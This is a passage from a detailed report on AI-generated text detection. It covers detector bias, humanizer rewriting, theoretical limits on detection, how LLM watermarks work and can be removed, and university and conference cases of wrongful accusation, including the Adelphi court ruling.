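In the same test, Originality.ai did better on the professional texts than on those by students of English as a foreign language. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058), but with so few texts, that is weak evidence that the detector treats the two groups equally. If Originality.ai had wrongly flagged five of 48 student texts and none of 48 professional ones, the p-value would have been almost the same, and a 10% false positive rate would be a serious problem for those students. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of language, because professionals are more skilled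 writers.

Turnitin, which has a financial interest in the result, evaluated its own detector and found no significant bias against people whose first language is not English, as long as a submission met the detector's minimum word count.

*AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) still argues that false positives are worst for students who learned English later. Do, who founded an education technology company, relies mainly on the 2023 results, but also cites a study in which a detector wrongly flagged none of 160 genuine student assignments. That result is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 2%.

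Detectors that learn from examples are less likely to have a large bias than those that only measure predictability, because developers can train them on non-native writing. But *Who Writes What* (2025) suggests that they might still flag less proficient writers, whose errors and unidiomatic phrases differ from the training data, and advanced learners, whose polished prose resembles an LLM's. The 61% rate very probably does not apply to the best current detectors, but none of these later results rules out a smaller bias.

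### Very short texts

Jabarian and Imas also looked separately at passages of under 50 words, about 160 from people and about 160 from each model. Across all genres and models, Pangram wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the human passages and missed 1.7% of the AI ones, while GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% and missed 9.5%. The researchers left out Originality.ai because it rejected some passages as too short. Some figures for single genres come from very small samples. Pangram's worst result, missing 22% of the news passages by Claude Opus 4, seems to be two misses out of nine.

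Low error rates on short texts would help in finding fake reviews, but even Pangram's would cause problems on a large website. With a false positive rate of 1.2%, a site that screened a million genuine short reviews would wrongly flag 12,000 of them.

### Writing by a person and a model together

People use LLMs to change their own writing more often than to write from scratch. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the messages about writing asked the model to edit, criticise, translate or otherwise work on the user's own text.

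If a student writes one paragraph of an essay and ChatGPT writes the next, each sentence has a clear author, and a detector can try to find the boundary. But if ChatGPT paraphrases the whole essay, each sentence expresses the student's idea in the model's words, so there is no right answer about which sentences are AI-written.

Detectors that classify text only as "human" or "AI" handle LLM-polished human writing badly. Thai and colleagues ran Pangram's then-current detector on human texts that LLMs had polished to different degrees, and it nearly always gave a score close to 0 or 1. *The False Positive Epidemic* reports that when GPT-4o polished texts only slightly, some detectors flagged 10% of them and others up to 75%.

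*Originality.ai Outperforms in Peer-Reviewed Study on AI Text Detection in Academic Writing*, the company's account of an outside study, shows a similar disagreement among detectors over human-written abstracts that an LLM had improved. The average AI scores were 97% from Originality.ai, 38% from GPTZero and 21% from ZeroGPT. The company presents its 97% as a success, but a scientist who wrote the abstract and used an LLM only to improve the English might well consider it a false accusation.

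The percentage a detector reports is also a poor measure of how much of an essay an LLM wrote. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test by Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University, who also founded an AI company. He ran 81 sample essays with known amounts of LLM text through Turnitin. It flagged none of the entirely human essays, but it often overstated the LLM's share when this was between 15% and 40%, and consistently understated it when it was between 70% and 100%.

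Turnitin's vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, told Times Higher Education that the company does not report scores below 20%, because it would rather miss some AI text than accuse people wrongly. This policy makes false positives rarer and probably helps explain the clean result for human essays. Johnston pointed out that the scores at least rose with the amount of AI text.

EditLens, the detector that Thai and colleagues built, estimates the amount of AI editing directly. They took human texts from before LLMs were common and had three LLMs edit them using 303 different instructions, from fixing mistakes to making a text more descriptive. For each pair, they calculated

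amount of editing = 1 − similarity of the draft and the edited text

The researchers measured the similarity between a draft and its edited version in two ways. One method converts each whole text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the two lists. The other calculates the share of phrases in the edited text that have a close match in the draft. The researchers then trained a model to predict the amount of editing from the edited text alone, since a teacher rarely has the draft.

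Thai and colleagues checked whether these measures match what people notice by showing three experienced readers 100 human-written texts, each with two edited versions, and asking which version an AI had changed more. The readers and the measures agreed reasonably well but not closely, at about 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The phrase measure also ignores deletions, so it would record no editing if an LLM cut half an essay and changed nothing else.

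A university can set the threshold on EditLens's scale to suit its policy. When Thai and colleagues counted any AI-edited text as AI, EditLens was 94% accurate and Pangram's detector 81%. When they counted only fully generated text, the EditLens version trained on the whole-text measure was 96% accurate and Pangram's detector 92%. Most of EditLens's advantage therefore comes from recognising edited text. They also tested Binoculars, but its results are what one would expect if its threshold made it flag every text, so that comparison means little.

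Three of the four people behind EditLens worked at Pangram, which has since added this kind of grading to its commercial product. Pangram 3.0 can label a passage as lightly or moderately AI-assisted, according to the company's announcement, *Newly released AI detector Pangram 3.0 gives greater transparency* (Education Writers Association).

Other research supports the idea that edited text leaves detectable traces. Shan and colleagues found that general features of style barely distinguish edited from human text, but that some transition words do. "Notably" was 27 times as common in edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times. EditLens can learn from such words because it takes the text itself as input. *MixDetect*, which scores each word separately, ranks texts by the amount of editing in nearly the same order as EditLens (correlations of 0.91 and 0.94 on two test sets), though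 the two detectors could share the same mistakes. *MixDetect*'s scores hardly change when one person edits another person's writing.

Detectors like EditLens cannot recover the original draft, because the same final paragraph could have started as a nearly identical human paragraph or as three rough notes. Thai and colleagues acknowledge that the best possible prediction from the final text alone is the average amount of editing over all the drafts that could have led to it. Even a perfect version of EditLens would therefore give a misleading score to someone whose natural writing resembles LLM-edited text.

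### Other languages and new models

Most of these tests used only English. *Arabic machine-generated text detection* shows that detectors can work well in another language if researchers train them for it. Its best detectors reached an F1 score of 99% on formal writing (F1 combines sensitivity and predictive value into one number). They also worked reasonably well after the researchers randomly deleted over 90% of a text, but they had trouble with kinds of writing they were not trained on. Open Pangram, which several of the web estimates relied on, misses most AI text in languages other than English.

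New models can make an old detector useless. OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 was about 95% accurate in 2019. Jabarian and Imas tested a version of it as a baseline, and at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 95% of the human passages as AI-written. On news articles, it tended to give the human-written versions higher AI scores than the AI-written ones.

How well today's commercial detectors will work is less certain, because all the models in the Chicago test date from mid-2025 or earlier. Pangram's commercial detector did detect some AI-written web pages from 2026 that He and Govindan's system had missed. The University of Kentucky notes that companies also adjust existing models between releases, so a detector's accuracy can change within a semester. A university that bought a detector based on last year's test may not know how well it works now.

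### Text rewritten to avoid detection

Some people run LLM text through a humanizer, a tool that rewrites it so that detectors classify it as human-written. Jabarian and Imas ran all their AI passages through one humanizer and tested the detectors again. The ranges cover all the genres and models.

| Detector | AI text missed before rewriting | AI text missed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–2% | 0–5% |
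| Originality.ai | 0–4.5% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0–7% | 26–77% |

The rewriting can also damage the text. In one example from Jabarian and Imas, the humanized version of a news story about a bill that state senators had voted down blames "a recent court loss" that the earlier version did not mention. A student who submits such a text without reading it may avoid detection by the software but still make the marker suspicious.

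Other tests also found large drops in detection. In a 2023 test by Liang and colleagues, detection of college admission essays written by ChatGPT fell from 100% to at most 13% after ChatGPT revised them. *Trusting AI to detect AI* (2026) reports that up to 88% of AI-generated text escaped detection after editing.

*Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky, 2026) compares three detection methods and their combinations before and after a humanizer rewrote the AI texts. The F1 score of Binoculars fell from 0.75 to 0.55, that of a classifier from 0.76 to 0.66, and that of the best combination from 0.81 to 0.67. Half of the 402 texts in the second test were written by humans, so flagging every text would have given an F1 score of 0.67, and no method did noticeably better. Shportko and Verbitsky's description of the classifier as resilient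 therefore seems too generous.

Retraining a detector on rewritten text seems to help, though the evidence is limited. Shportko and Verbitsky did not try it, but they cite RADAR, a 2023 detector that was trained on paraphrased text and was over 31% more accurate than earlier methods. That doesn't show that retraining restores all the lost accuracy, or that the gain would hold against a new humanizer. Pangram's result in the Chicago test shows that a detector can withstand one particular tool, but it is little evidence that the detector would withstand a new one. The five skilled freelance readers whom Russell and colleagues recruited also outperformed most detectors on rewritten articles.

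Jabarian and Imas expect a continuing contest between detectors, models and humanizers. They recommend routine public audits of detectors, similar to regulators' stress tests of banks, so that institutions can adjust their thresholds before large-scale abuse develops.

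## What mathematics says about the limits of detection

How much human text and LLM text differ limits how well any detector can tell them apart. Researchers have expressed this limit as an exact bound, and some have concluded from it that detection will eventually fail. The bound is correct, but it depends on the size of this difference, which nobody can measure directly. Tests of the best detectors show that the difference is still large for unedited text from fairly recent models, so the bound matters most for short texts, edited texts and texts by people who happen to write like an LLM.

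### The best possible detector

Total variation distance (TV) measures how different two sources of text are, such as an LLM and a person. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that the LLM's text falls in the set and the probability that the person's text does. TV is 0 if both sources produce each text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

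Suppose that comments on a website come in only three kinds, and that nothing distinguishes two comments of the same kind.

| Kind of comment | Share of human comments | Share of LLM comments |
|---|---|---|
| Short complaint | 50% | 35% |
| Plain argument | 30% | 25% |
| Polished argument | 20% | 40% |

The largest gap is 20 percentage points, for polished arguments, so TV is 0.2.

A detector with a threshold picks out a set of texts to flag. Its sensitivity is the chance that an LLM's text falls in that set, and its false positive rate is the chance that a person's text does. The two therefore can't differ by more than TV:

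sensitivity ≤ false positive rate + TV

A detector that flags every polished comment has a sensitivity of 40% and a false positive rate of 20%, which is exactly at the limit. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the same limit as an error rate. If half of all texts come from an LLM, even the best possible detector misjudges a share of (1 − TV) ÷ 2. That is 40% in this example, compared with 50% for guessing. Perfect detection needs a TV of 1, which would mean that the LLM never produces a text a person could have written.

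Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this limit to bound a detector's AUROC, which measures its performance at all thresholds at once. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a graph of sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. Mitchell and colleagues used the same measure for DetectGPT: the chance that a random LLM text ranks above a random human one. The curve can't rise above the false positive rate plus TV, or above 1, and the area under that ceiling is the bound:

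AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. With a TV of 0.9, it is at most 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405, or 0.995.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible sensitivity with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.995, a detector limited to 1% false positives would miss at least 9% of LLM texts. Real detectors can also fall far below these ceilings. In the website example, a detector with the same limit would catch the most LLM comments by flagging one polished comment in 20 at random. That would catch 2% of the LLM comments, although the bound allows 21%.

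### How different human and LLM text are

The bound applies to any two sources, so it has no practical consequences without a value for TV. Nobody can calculate TV for real essays, because there are too many possible essays to estimate how likely each one is. Sadasivan and colleagues tried two substitutes. They calculated TV exactly for three-word sequences in an artificial language and found that larger networks imitated the language more closely. They also compared GPT-2 output with web text, after sorting the vocabulary into five groups and replacing each word with its group. TV again fell as the models got larger. Grouping the words removes most of the differences between texts, so the values themselves mean little. The downward trend is more informative, but it comes from models trained only to imitate text.

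Today's chatbots get further training on people's ratings of their answers. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that this can make the chatbots' word choices less varied. A better chatbot therefore does not necessarily write more like a typical person.

TV is at least a detector's sensitivity minus its false positive rate, so test results give a minimum for TV. Pangram's results in Jabarian and Imas's test imply a TV of about 0.97 or more for those texts, so the bound allows highly accurate detection of them. Test results can't show that TV is small or that detection is impossible, because a detector that fails may simply be a poor one, as Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*.

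*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) makes the pessimistic case that detection is a "transient phenomenon", because LLM training aims to match human writing and will eventually come close enough. This may prove true, but there is little sign of it yet. Claude Fable 5.2 could attribute 971 of 973 texts to the right AI company, so the total variation distance (TV) between different companies' models must be close to 1. If two models are that far apart, at least one of them must be about 0.5 or more away from human writing, just as two cities 100 miles apart can't both be within 40 miles of a third.

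Someone could still train a model to imitate a particular group of writers, which would reduce TV for that group. Light editing reduces it too. If an LLM only corrects the commas in a careful writer's essay, many people could have written the result unaided, and no future detector will reliably identify it from the wording.

### More text, more evidence

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the pessimists had considered only one text at a time. If the two sources differ at all, a detector can be made as accurate as one likes with enough independent samples. The number of samples needed is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the sources.

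Suppose 60% of an LLM's comments have a certain feature, compared with 50% of people's. A single comment is then very weak evidence of whether an LLM wrote it. Among 100 independent comments from one account, about 60 should have the feature if an LLM wrote them and about 50 if a person did, with a standard deviation of about 5. A cut-off at 55 would be wrong about 16% of the time. With 400 comments, the expected numbers are 240 and 200 and the standard deviation is about 10, so a cut-off at 220 would be wrong about 2% of the time. If the LLM's rate were 55% instead of 60%, the same accuracy would take 1,600 comments.

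This is why a long text is easier to judge than a short comment, and an account with hundreds of posts is easier still. It is also why researchers can estimate the LLM share of a million abstracts from how often a word like "these" appears, even though the word is useless as evidence about any one abstract.

The bound and the reply are consistent, as Schnell explains. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the two sources become more alike, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence it takes to exploit any remaining difference. In practice, it matters who can get more evidence. A teacher usually has only one essay. But *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that anyone who suspects a chatbot can keep prompting it for more text.

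In experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues estimated that the best possible detector's AUROC would rise from 0.58 if it looked at single words to 0.97 if it looked at six-word phrases. This estimate is weak evidence because they had only about 500 human and 500 LLM passages from each collection. Most six-word phrases appear only once in a sample that small, so even two sets of human articles would have seemed almost completely different. Their tests of existing detectors are better evidence. AUROC rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the detectors received more text. Detection still improved with longer texts after a paraphrasing tool had reworded them, though performance was lower.

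### Sentences are not independent samples

The calculation with 400 comments assumes that the comments are independent of one another. Sentences in an essay share a subject, a writer and often a prompt, so each new one adds less information than the last. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent sentences and found that detection requires more sentences when the dependence is stronger.

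The loss can be large. Suppose the account posts its 400 comments in batches of 20 on the same subject, and that the feature has a correlation of 0.5 between comments in the same batch. By the standard formula for clustered samples, they are worth

400 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 38

independent comments. The error rate would then be about 27%, not 2%.

Extra text also can't correct a wrong assumption about how someone normally writes. If a person uses the feature in 60% of the comments they write themselves, perhaps because they learned English from textbooks, 400 comments will only make a false accusation look more certain. This is less of a problem in a large collection by many writers because individual habits average out, but researchers still need to know how often those writers would use the feature without an LLM.

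Garland builds a version of the bound around this variety. A university doesn't compare LLM text with one kind of human text. It compares it with the writing of thousands of students, and it seldom knows how the student in question usually writes. If some share of students have writing within a certain TV of LLM text, then

average false positive rate ≥ share of such students × (sensitivity − that TV)

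Suppose the writing of 10% of students is within 0.05 of LLM text and a detector has a sensitivity of 80%. The detector must wrongly flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5%, of student-written essays. If the university instead caps the false positive rate at 1% for every student, the detector can catch at most 1% + 5%, or 6%, of LLM essays.

These numbers are only illustrative, and Garland acknowledges that nobody has measured the true ones. Based partly on the 2023 test with TOEFL essays, Garland considers it realistic that 5% to 20% of students at diverse universities write this much like an LLM. Results from the best current detectors suggest a much lower figure, at least for other kinds of writer. Given Pangram's results in the Chicago test, and assuming its true false positive rate is at most 0.15%, Garland's formula implies that writers within 0.05 of LLM text produced at most about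 0.2% of the human passages, none of which were student essays.

The overlap between student and LLM text depends on the assignment as well as the student. Garland expects more overlap when everyone has to summarise the same article in 500 words, because the task leaves both students and LLMs less freedom, and less when students write about their own experience. A detector that works for one assignment may therefore not work for another in the same course.

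### How a watermark works

A watermark increases TV deliberately, by giving an LLM's text a hidden pattern that a person would almost never produce by chance.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple scheme. Before the LLM picks each word, a program combines the previous word with a secret key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random into favoured words and others. It then makes the favoured words somewhat more likely. The division changes with every word, so a reader doesn't notice any particular word appearing too often. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the divisions and count how many words in a text were favoured at the point where they appear.

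A person who doesn't know the lists will hit favoured words only by chance. The test measures how far the count exceeds chance, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

where T is the number of words, G is the number of favoured ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each favoured list. If a text has 200 words and half of the vocabulary is favoured each time, chance gives about 100 favoured words. If the text has 130, then

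z = (130 − 100) ÷ √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 ÷ 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text if z is above 4, which should wrongly flag about three in 100,000 texts without the watermark. A university that checked 10,000 human-written essays would probably flag none. Here too, longer texts are easier to detect. If 65% of the words are favoured, z is only 2.1 for a 50-word comment but 8.5 for an 800-word essay.

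With a threshold of 4, the scheme detected 98.4% of 200-token passages from a small LLM in their experiments (tokens are words or pieces of words). Most of the passages it missed were very predictable, often because the LLM had memorised them. After "Barack", for example, the next word is almost certainly "Obama", whether or not that word is on the list.

The great advantage of a watermark over an ordinary detector is that one can calculate the false positive rate instead of estimating it from samples of human writing. Because the lists are random, a limited vocabulary or a formal style shouldn't by itself make a text look watermarked. But the calculation is only approximate. If a writer repeats a phrase whose second word happens to be on the list, each repetition adds another favoured word to the total, unless the program counts the phrase only once. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) tested 4,000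 texts without a watermark and found that their z-scores did not quite follow the expected bell curve, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that z-scores give more false positives than the theory predicts. A university would need to check the rate on real essays before punishing anyone on this evidence.

### Watermarks in use

Google was the first large provider to put a text watermark into regular use. Dathathri and colleagues explain that its system, SynthID-Text, chooses each word through a small tournament. In an example with three rounds, the LLM draws eight candidate words in its usual way, possibly with repeats. The key and the preceding few words determine three random scores of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The system pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher first score in each pair, breaking ties at random. It then compares the remaining four by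 their second scores and the last two by their third. Watermarked text therefore has unusually high scores on average, which someone with the key can check.

In the version that Google calls non-distortionary, the tournament doesn't change how likely each word is on average over the random scores, so the watermark is clear to someone with the key but gives other readers no extra evidence. Google compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality from the watermark. It now watermarks text from the Gemini app and, according to a reply on its developer forum (*Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*), also text that other companies' software gets from Gemini.

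Other providers held back for longer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) records that OpenAI had developed a text watermark but worried that people could tamper with it and that it would stigmatise non-native English speakers. The concern about stigma is probably about correct flags, since people who use an LLM to improve their English would have the mark in their writing more often. A new EU law that requires marking has since changed the companies' position. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (October 2026) announced that the company was extending its marking to text in the EU. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models that support it, although the mark may be unreliable on six older ones under some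 settings. Anthropic offers its detector only to approved organisations, including educational ones.

Each company has its own watermarking key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from Gemini. Not finding a watermark also doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. Watermarks work poorly on short passages and on facts, where the LLM has little choice of words. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words, which could leave less room for a watermark.

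Editing causes the same problem for watermarks as for other detectors. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word. If Claude only corrects the grammar, it may change too little for the mark to be detected, but Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that proofreading can sometimes leave a detectable mark. Anthropic says that a watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

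### Removal and unmarked models

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under two assumptions, no watermark can withstand every determined attempt to remove it. They assume that the person removing it can judge whether a text is a good answer to the original request, and can make small random changes that often preserve the text's quality and eventually lead to a wide range of other good answers. A watermark with few false positives can mark only a small share of all the good answers, so these changes can lead to an unmarked one. The person doesn't need to know the watermark's key or preserve the text's original meaning, since a student, for example, would be satisfied with any essay that earned the same grade.

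Both assumptions seem reasonable for ordinary essays, and Zhang and colleagues argue that they will become easier to satisfy as models improve. They also removed three published watermarks with only a small loss of quality. But the theorem concerns what they call strong watermarks, which would have to survive any feasible attempt at removal. A weak watermark survives only limited changes, but it makes cheating less convenient and can still identify text that somebody copied without much thought, as many students and careless content farms presumably do.

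Some watermarks can also be forged. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that an outsider could learn enough about them to write text that falsely carried one. A detected watermark is therefore strong evidence that the pattern did not arise by chance, but weaker evidence that nobody forged it to make the text look LLM-written.

The larger gap is that many LLMs have no watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues warned in 2023 that watermarking could not prevent misuse unless all the major models had it. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no text watermark at DeepSeek, Meta, xAI or Zhipu AI, several of which release open-weight models that anyone can download. Some of these companies may have added one since, but they can't enforce a watermark like SynthID-Text on open-weight models, because the program that adds it is separate from the model and whoever runs the model can use a different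 program. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement whom OpenAI banned had described an operation that ran AI models on its own computers. Watermarks in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would not help identify comments from that operation's models, and many such comments are too short for an ordinary detector to judge individually.

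## What happened when institutions relied on detection

Even a good detector leads to wrongful accusations when a university runs it on every essay and staff treat its scores as proof. Some students waited months for their universities to clear them, and at least one went to court. Many universities have since switched their detectors off, while some academic conferences now reject papers based on what a detector or hidden trap found. On social media and review sites, a more basic problem is that detecting LLM text doesn't show whether a comment is fake, since people also write fake comments and LLMs can write honest ones.

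### The arithmetic of accusation

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays in a term, LLMs wrote 1,000 of them, and the university's detector has a sensitivity of 80%. The detector correctly flags 800 essays. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 90 of the 9,000 essays that students wrote themselves. With a rate of 5%, it flags 450. The table also covers a much lower false positive rate, closer to the best test results, and a university where LLMs wrote only 100 of the essays.

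| LLM-written essays in 10,000 | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrongful flags | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 800 | 9 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 100 | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |

Plausibly, one student essay in ten is mostly AI-written. Roberts, in *Catch them or trust them?*, reports Turnitin's finding that 10% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 were more than 80% AI-written. That figure comes from a detector, though, and the share must vary a lot between courses. So the same detector score is weaker evidence of AI use in a small seminar where students discuss their drafts every week than in a large online course.

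The risk to an honest student also builds up over a degree. If a student submits 40 essays and the false positive rate is 1%, the chance of at least one wrongful flag is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

or 33%. With a rate of 5% it is 87%, and with 0.1% it is 4%. The chance of two or more flags at the 1% rate is about 6%, which matters at universities that punish a second offence more severely.

These figures assume the detector's mistakes are independent, which they probably aren't, because a student's style carries over from one essay to the next. Suppose 5% of honest students write in a way that the detector flags a fifth of the time, and it never flags the rest. The average false positive rate is still 1%, but each student in that 5% can expect about eight flags in 40 essays. A misconduct panel would naturally take eight flags as much stronger evidence than one, even though all eight have the same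 innocent cause.

Universities have made rough estimates of how many false positives a detector would produce. Vanderbilt University calculated in 2023 that a 1% false positive rate would have meant around 750 wrongful flags among the 75,000 papers it received in 2022, nearly all from before ChatGPT. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, a memo to instructors at Washington State University, Davis (2026) applied the same rate to 148,547 assessments from autumn 2024 and got about 1,485. That is slightly too high, because only human-written work can produce a false positive. If LLMs wrote a tenth of the assessments, the figure would be about 1,340. The 1% rate is a bigger source of uncertainty, since it comes from Turnitin's claims and not from tests on the university's own students.

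### The Adelphi ruling

In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-semester student at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted an essay for a world history course. He is autistic and had worked on the essay with a tutor from the university's support programme. Turnitin's detector gave it an AI score of 100%. His professor, who also thought the essay didn't sound like him, gave it a zero and reported him.

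Newby denied using AI and sent the university results from two other detectors that had classified the essay as human-written. The academic integrity officer found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day the professor wrote to Newby that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, but the system seemed to hold students responsible by default unless they objected again. He advised Newby to object. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later.

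In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York judge annulled Adelphi's finding against Newby and ordered the university to remove it from his record. She did not decide whether Newby had used AI or whether Turnitin's detector works, because in such cases a court asks only whether a private university followed its own rules and had a rational basis for its decision. She found that the professor's email undermined his own accusation and that the officer had not considered the other detectors' results. Adelphi had also denied Newby the adviser its rules promised, and his appeal was not meaningful because it went to the person who had made the original decision.

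The two favourable results were weak evidence, because students, like teachers, can keep trying detectors until one gives the result they want. But Adelphi needed some reason to believe one detector over two others. According to Newsday, it told the court that Turnitin's tool was reliable and that the professor had also drawn on ten years of grading. Newby's mother told the newspaper that the family had spent six figures on legal fees. Few families could afford that to contest a compulsory workshop, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how many accusations are wrong.

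A university can also win such a case without a detector. Steptoe, an American law firm, contrasts Newby's case with that of a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled over an exam. A professor had suspected AI because the answers didn't match the student's earlier writing and contained ideas that the course had not covered. A federal court dismissed the student's lawsuit in October 2025 because the university had followed a fair procedure, giving him detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal. The evidence was not necessarily better than in Newby's case, since a professor's sense of style can be wrong more often than a good detector.

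Steptoe advises universities to treat a flag as a lead and to let students challenge the detector's reliability. Such a challenge is hard to make because, as Goldbach (2026) points out in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, a detector gives a number but no reason for flagging the text, so the student has nothing specific to answer.

### Thousands of accusations in Australia

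*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) cites internal documents showing that Australian Catholic University registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

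The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 concerned anything else, so an even split between AI and other confirmed breaches would mean no more than about 1,200 breaches. Another 1,500 referrals were dismissed, so either the documents overstate AI's share or more than half of the referrals led to neither a confirmed breach nor a dismissal. The university would not say how many of the accused students were innocent, and this can't be inferred from the number of dismissals, because a panel may dismiss a case against a student who did cheat.

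The university also said it immediately dismissed any case that relied only on Turnitin's detector. Emails and documents obtained by Bergin's employer, the Australian broadcaster ABC, indicate that staff regularly relied on it alone. After a report rated a paramedic student's essay 84% AI, he gave the university dozens of pages of evidence that he had written it himself. When he asked for the evidence against him, he received a copy of his essay without the highlighting. Integrity officers also asked students for handwritten notes and their internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended.

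A nursing student called Madeleine waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs, and she believes this was part of the reason she didn't get a graduate position. The university has said it regrets the effect of delays on some students. It dropped the detector in March 2025, more than a year after it became aware of problems with it.

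The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) describes falsely accused students in such cases as "carrying the burden of proof for their innocence". Little systematic research exists on how this affects them. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a study that compared only 22 students who had faced a misconduct investigation of any kind with more than 1,000 other students.

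### Rules against relying on a score

Turnitin tells universities not to use its AI scores as the sole basis for acting against a student, and many universities have made this a rule. The University of Melbourne kept the detector on those terms. But interviews by Farrago, a student magazine there, with students, tutors and student advocates suggest that staff often don't clearly distinguish a flag from evidence.

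Washington State University did not allow instructors to base a case on a detector alone, yet Davis reports that a third of the AI cases that reached a hearing board there between 2023 and 2025 failed because they had no other evidence. The board found none of these students responsible, so the rule worked in that sense, but they still had to go through a hearing. Some of them may also have cheated, and an instructor with better evidence might have won those cases.

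The university cancelled the detector in February 2026. Davis cited the false positives, the distress they caused and students' inability to see the reports. Some instructors objected. A post on the WSU Faculty Senate forum, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, complained that the tool had been cancelled mid-semester because of uses the university already prohibited. Some instructors had used a flag only as a reason to compare an essay with the student's earlier work. They now had no replacement, and not every course could move its writing into the classroom.

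Washington State University's *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors* recommends using several kinds of corroborating evidence instead of a detector score. This is fairer to students but takes more of an instructor's time.

### Universities that switched detectors off

Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023, four months after it appeared. Davis names six other large American universities that had banned detectors from academic integrity cases by 2026, including Berkeley and Michigan State. Yale has disabled Turnitin's detector and Cornell doubts that detection will provide a workable solution, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). By October, AFP had reported the trend in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026). These universities are mostly well-known research institutions, however, and Newsday reports that professors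 at many colleges still use detectors.

Some of the research behind these decisions is old. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites 2023 tests by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, theoretical work from the same year by Sadasivan and colleagues, and studies of bias against students whose first language isn't English. The 2023 tests are weak evidence about the best detectors of 2025, but Waterloo was deciding about Turnitin's detector, which still made many mistakes in a 2026 test.

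South African universities disagree about whether to use AI detectors. Mashabane (2026), in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, asked nine of them about their policies. The University of Cape Town disabled its detector in October 2025, Stellenbosch stopped using Turnitin's at the end of that year, and the University of the Free State announced that it would stop on July 1, 2026. The University of the Witwatersrand never used one but would reconsider if a sufficiently accurate tool appeared. North-West University still uses a detector as a first indicator, citing accuracy above 98% and a false positive rate below 1%.

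Hanelie Adendorff of Stellenbosch warned of "an enforcement illusion", the belief that detection lets a university control AI use. Sukaina Walji of Cape Town said that removing the detector had led to more honest conversations about learning. Neither university gave figures on whether cheating rose or fell afterwards.

### Conferences that reject papers

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS used a detector more carefully than most universities did, but with harsher results. In 2026 it required anyone submitting a position paper, which argues for a view, to write the text themselves and use AI only for copyediting or similarly minor changes. NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 of about 970 submissions and ask for proof of compliance from those who submitted another 123.

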